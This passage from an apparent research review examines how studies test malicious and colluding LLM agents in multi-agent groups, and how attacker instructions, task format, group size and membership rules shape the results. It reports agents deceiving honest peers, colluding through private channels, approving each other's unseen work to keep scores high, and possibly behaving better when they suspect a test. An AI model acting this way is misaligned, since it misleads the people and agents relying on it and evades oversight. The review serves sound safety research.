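| Amayuelas and colleagues | Instructions, with a wrong answer | Others' answers and reasons | 1 of 3 | Multiple-choice questions | Majority vote | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, three small open models | Change in the vote's accuracy and in agreement with the attacker |
| Tao and colleagues | Instructions, with a wrong answer and named accomplices | Public conversation | 2 of 5 | Exam questions, maths, code | One agent decides | DeepSeek-V3.1, two Qwen3 models | Share of questions on which the group is misled |
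| Hu and colleagues | Instructions, with a false claim | A pool of true posts | 3 against 1 or 5 readers | Judging rumours | None, a vote or a judge | 14 models | Share of rumours believed |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Instructions and harmful tools | Others' roles and tools | 1 or 2 of 4 | Professional tasks with tools | None | Ten models | Whether the harmful action happens |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Instructions to prevent agreement | Others' numbers and reasons | 1 to 4, with 8 honest | Agreeing on a number | Two-thirds vote to stop | Qwen3-14B | Games ending in valid agreement |
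| Ju and colleagues | Edited facts and persuasion training | Its own model only | 1 of 5 | Recalling facts | None | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Share of other agents giving the planted answer |
| Sun and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Others' positions and personalities | 1 of 4 | Agreeing on a number | All honest agents must agree | GPT-4o | Games ending in agreement |
| *Persuasion from Within* | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Others' instructions, past transcripts | 1 of 4 | Agreeing on a number; multiple-choice questions | All honest agents must agree; majority of honest agents | Qwen3.5-9B | Games ending in agreement; honest agents' accuracy |
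| *Colosseum*, main test | A private channel, no harmful goal | No attacker | 2 in each group | Dividing up software tickets | None | 19 models | Regret; a judge's rating of messages |
| Shi, Zhang and Yang | A scoring rule, no harmful goal | No attacker | Both of 2 | Checking each other's work | None | Ten models | Runs in which both approve unseen work |

Of the ten, only Amayuelas and colleagues counted the attacker's own vote when choosing the group's answer. The attackers in the games run by Berdoz and colleagues also voted, but only on whether to stop.

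### What the attacker is told

In seven of the studies, the researchers gave the attacker an explicit harmful goal, through its instructions or its training reward. *Colosseum* describes how far such a goal pulls an agent away from the group's with a number λ between 0 and 1:

goal pursued = (1 − λ) × the group's goal + λ × a hidden goal.

A loyal agent has λ = 0, and an agent that ignores the group has λ = 1. Auditors use λ, which the agents themselves don't calculate, to compare agents' instructions with their behaviour. Collusion is unprompted if the instructions imply λ = 0 but the behaviour implies a higher value. If the instructions already imply λ > 0, the experiment can only measure how well agents follow them, not how often agents would misbehave without such instructions.

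The wording of those orders also affects the damage. In the hospital task, a coalition that controlled the shared supplies did serious damage when ordered to harm the system, but left the overall result about as good as normal when ordered to serve its own interests. Experiments that assign destructive goals will therefore show more harm than those that assign selfish ones, though selfish collusion is probably more common outside the laboratory. But a model that follows hostile orders badly, as GPT-4o did in 2024, makes the threat look smaller than it is.

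Many attackers are also given a wrong answer in advance. They don't have to know the right answer or invent a plausible alternative, which probably makes attacks look easier than they are, especially on open-ended tasks. But a randomly chosen wrong answer may be less tempting than one the attacker would have picked, which would make attacks look harder.

Berdoz and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving their attackers no target number, but that changed the kind of failure they could observe. The attackers mostly caused games to run out of time and rarely led the group to a bad number. Yet their main instructions counted any agreement among the honest agents as a loss, and their voting instructions described a vote to continue as "usually best", so they had little reason to steer the group towards a bad number. The finding may reflect these instructions as much as the honest agents'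 weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one attack strategy.

Knowing the other agents' instructions should help an attacker, so results that rely on it probably overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do, though the effect seems modest. The debate attack in *Persuasion from Within* kept most of its strength when the researchers reworded those instructions. Tao and colleagues' attackers saw only the public conversation, as any group member would, and still misled the group on about half the questions.

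### What the honest agents are told

Most experiments do not warn the honest agents that someone may be lying to them. This probably exaggerates how easily a malicious agent persuades them, since an operator who expected attacks could add a warning. But warnings can also do harm. In games that Berdoz and colleagues ran without attackers, Qwen3-14B groups agreed less often and took about twice as long when their instructions mentioned possible attackers.

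In that comparison, the instructions without a warning told the agents that there were no malicious agents and that everyone was cooperative. The gap therefore measures the difference between a warning and a reassurance, and it might be smaller if the warning were compared with instructions that didn't mention attackers at all. The researchers also report the comparison only for games without attackers, so it doesn't show whether a warning helps when attackers are present.

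Agents may also guess that they are being tested. *Colosseum* used realistic, interactive simulations to make this less likely but did not measure whether it happened. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, studies of unprompted collusion will underestimate it. Agents explicitly told to attack are less likely to be affected, because misbehaving is their assigned task.

### Questions with a few fixed answers

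Multiple-choice questions make experiments easy to score, but they probably exaggerate the harm from bad votes. With four options, an honest agent that makes a random mistake picks the attacker's wrong answer a third of the time. In open-ended work, honest mistakes would rarely match the attacker's answer. Multiple choice can also hide damage, because an answer can't be mostly right but contain a dangerous flaw.

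Tao and colleagues' detailed results show how much the task can matter. The table averages results across their three models and all the attacks of each type.

| Average attack success (%) | Independent attackers | Colluding attackers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 43.2 | 48.7 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 30.7 | 52.0 | 21.3 |

A study that used only MMLU would have found collusion's advantage over independent attacks to be about a quarter as large as it was on code. The format may not fully explain the difference, because one of the two independent attacks stated false facts, which suits a test of general knowledge better than a programming task.

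Kavathekar and colleagues moved further from multiple-choice questions by giving agents multi-step tasks and measuring whether they used harmful tools. An attack on these tasks must cause a harmful action as well as a false belief, so success rates measured on multiple-choice questions may not apply.

### Who belongs to the group

Testing on small groups makes a single bad vote look more damaging than it would be in a large group. If honest agents are each right 80% of the time, independently, replacing one with an attacker that is always wrong lowers the accuracy of a group of three by 25.6 percentage points, but that of a group of nine by only 3.7. This calculation leaves out persuasion, which may not weaken in the same way as groups grow. In the number game, the attacker in *Persuasion from Within* remained effective against as many as eight honest agents.

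Most groups also use copies of one model. An argument that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest, so these groups are probably easier to attack than mixed ones. Nilayam and colleagues mixed models and found that an honest agent running on a different model made their groups more resilient. Even *Colosseum*, which covered 19 models, mostly used the same model for every agent in a group.

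The studies often use small or old models, which makes the victims look easier to mislead than current models are. In *MADBench*, the same kind of attack succeeded much less often on newer models. But the attacker is usually a weak model too, and a stronger one might argue better. Testing old victims against old attackers can't show whether attackers or victims gain more as models improve.

Finally, nearly all the experiments fix the group's membership in advance and give agents no lasting identity or reputation. Honest agents therefore can't learn to distrust a member that has misled them, which favours the attacker, but the group is also protected from attackers who would add agents or return under another name. Under the classical rule, a group of seven can withstand two Byzantine members. If each of those two adds another malicious agent, the group has nine members, four of them malicious,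 and would need at least thirteen to be safe. Yang and colleagues therefore regard claims about a tolerable share of attackers as incomplete unless the system also has rules for who may join and who counts as a member.

Most attempts to relax this assumption come from research on defences. Yang and colleagues list three systems, DynaTrust, A-Trust and Ev-Trust, that adjust an agent's influence according to its past behaviour or its messages. The July 2026 incident is a rare example of open membership in practice, because agents joined the message board whenever they found it.

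### Removing the interaction

Even with realistic assumptions, an attack on a group of agents may reveal nothing specific to groups, because a single agent reading the same false argument might have made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by removing the interaction between the agents and checking whether the failure remains, shrinks or disappears.

In a hypothetical debate, four honest agents and one attacker discuss 200 questions, and the group gives the attacker's wrong answer to 60 of them. A researcher then gives the same questions to a single agent, with the attacker's argument pasted below each one.

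| Attacker's answer given by the single agent | Interpretation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 58 of 200 | The argument works just as well without a group | Inherited |
| 24 of 200 | The argument works alone, but the group makes it worse | Amplified |
| 0 of 200 | The failure needs several agents | Composition-induced |

In the first case, the two-question difference could easily be chance, and the real problem is that the model accepts bad arguments. In the second, the interaction accounts for 36 of the 60 failures, perhaps because agents that the attacker has persuaded repeat its argument to the others. The third result could occur if the attacker gave each honest agent a different piece of a false argument, each harmless alone, and the group put the pieces together.

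Collusion belongs to a fourth class, which Yang and colleagues call structurally multi-agent. It is defined by a relation between agents, so a version with one agent would be meaningless. A researcher has to keep the group and change the relation. Suppose two attackers that back the same wrong answer succeed on 90 questions when they can read each other's messages and on 62 when they can't. The difference of 28 questions is an estimate of what coordinating their messages adds. The main test in *Colosseum* similarly compares groups with and without a private channel.

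The result of the test depends on what the researcher removes. In the invented debate, the researcher could have removed the attacker's argument along with the group, leaving one agent to reconsider each question alone. That agent might choose the attacker's answer only 10 times. The weakness would then look amplified, whereas the first version of the test, with 58 errors out of 200, would class it as inherited. Researchers should therefore state whether their control removes the other agents, the misleading text or both.

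In *Lying with Truths*, the victims read the posts separately and were misled before any vote took place, and adding a vote or a judge did not make the deception more successful. Under the test, the failure therefore looks inherited on the readers' side, although Yang and colleagues list the paper among attacks on collective decisions.

The four classes also leave out the possibility that being in a group protects agents. In the experiments by Ju and colleagues, Gemma 7B, tested alone, accepted 96% of the planted facts it read in a message. In a group, the unedited agents ended up giving the planted answer 47% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that removing interaction can make failures more common.

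### What the evaluations left out

Yang and colleagues also audited 44 works that mainly evaluated the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one tested at least one effect that a single agent could also show, but only six of these compared the group with a single agent. Thirty-six tested at least one effect that has no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of these varied the relation between the agents in a way that isolated that relation's influence. Some works tested both kinds of effect and are counted in both groups.

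Only 18 of the 44 works gave an exact number of agents, and without that number a reader can't work out how much a single vote matters. Membership was fixed in 42 of the works. In the other two, agents could create new agents, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator.

Thirteen works calculated their own attack success rates, but they counted different events as success. Suppose four honest agents and one attacker hold ten debates, and the attacker converts exactly one honest agent in six of them. The attack succeeds on 15% of honest agents, since it converts 6 out of 40. It succeeds in 60% of debates if converting one agent is enough, and in none if the attacker has to win the majority vote, since it never gets more than two of the five votes. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are counting, for example by writing "per-agent" or "per-run"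 success rate.

Twenty works recorded everything that happened during a run, but only one specified which events depended on which others. A full record can show that one agent received a false message and another later made a mistake, but not that the message caused the mistake. Researchers would need to replay the run without the message to establish that.

In a review of 116 papers on agent security, Chu also found that no benchmark covered attacks that build up over several sessions. Ahn and Chang's memory attack, which plants notes during earlier tasks, shows why such tests matter.

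### Does earlier work depend on explicit goals and training?

People often describe earlier research as relying on explicit attack objectives, reinforcement learning or optimizing a model's parameters. They are mostly right about the attack objectives. Seven of the ten studies in the first table gave an attacker a harmful goal, and Ju and colleagues built a falsehood into the model.

The part about training fits far fewer studies. Only Sun and colleagues and *Persuasion from Within* used reinforcement learning, and Ju and colleagues changed parameters by other means. The other five attack studies, including the 2024 experiment that later work often builds on, used only instructions, so attacks that need no training are not new.

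In most attack studies, researchers write the harmful goal themselves, usually in a prompt, but by 2026 a smaller and newer group of studies had examined what agents do without one. The main test in *Colosseum* gave agents ordinary cooperative instructions. Shi, Zhang and Yang gave agents a scoring rule that conflicted with the rule the agents had to follow, and *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* offered agents an unfair advantage that they could refuse. Researchers in these studies did not supply a harmful goal, but they still arranged the opportunity or the incentive to misbehave.

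### The case for strong assumptions

Strong assumptions are not necessarily a flaw. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that security research should prepare for whatever is mathematically or physically possible, instead of waiting for incidents. It lists among its threats a checking agent that always accepts another agent's work to keep success rates high. Shi, Zhang and Yang later observed much the same behaviour in their experiments.

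Testing against a worst-case attacker can also put an upper limit on the damage to expect from weaker ones. If a group withstands an attacker that knows the group's instructions, has a target answer and has trained against the group, it should also withstand an attacker that has fewer of these advantages but is otherwise the same. When researchers instruct the attacker, they also know which agent is malicious and what its goal is, so they can run the same questions with an honest agent in its place and check whether a detector identifies the right agent.

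The first argument fails if the attacker is not the worst case. A group that withstood the prompted attacker in *Persuasion from Within* could still have failed against the trained one, and even that attacker was not trained against the defences. Berdoz and colleagues did not allow their attackers to forge identities, block messages or tell different agents different things, so an attacker without these restrictions might do more damage than they found.

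A theoretical worst-case guarantee can also fail because the honest agents do not follow the procedure it assumes, as in Anand and Pappas's number games.

A limit on damage also doesn't show how likely the damage is. If an attack lowers a group's accuracy by 43.5 points and one group in ten contains such an attacker, the average loss is about 4.4 points. If only one group in a thousand does, the average loss is about 0.04 points, and a defence that lowers every group's accuracy by one point would do more harm than the attacks it prevented. An operator can't determine which of these situations applies from experiments that plant an attacker in every group.

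The worst-case argument is weakest for misconduct that comes from incentives. A planted attacker is usually in the minority, and many defences rely on the honest agents to outvote, ignore or report it. In the game studied by Shi, Zhang and Yang, both agents had the same reason to approve unseen work, so there was no honest majority to protect the group. Testing with a more persuasive planted attacker would not have revealed this failure. Replacing one of the agents would not have fixed it either, because the new agent would have faced the same scoring rule.
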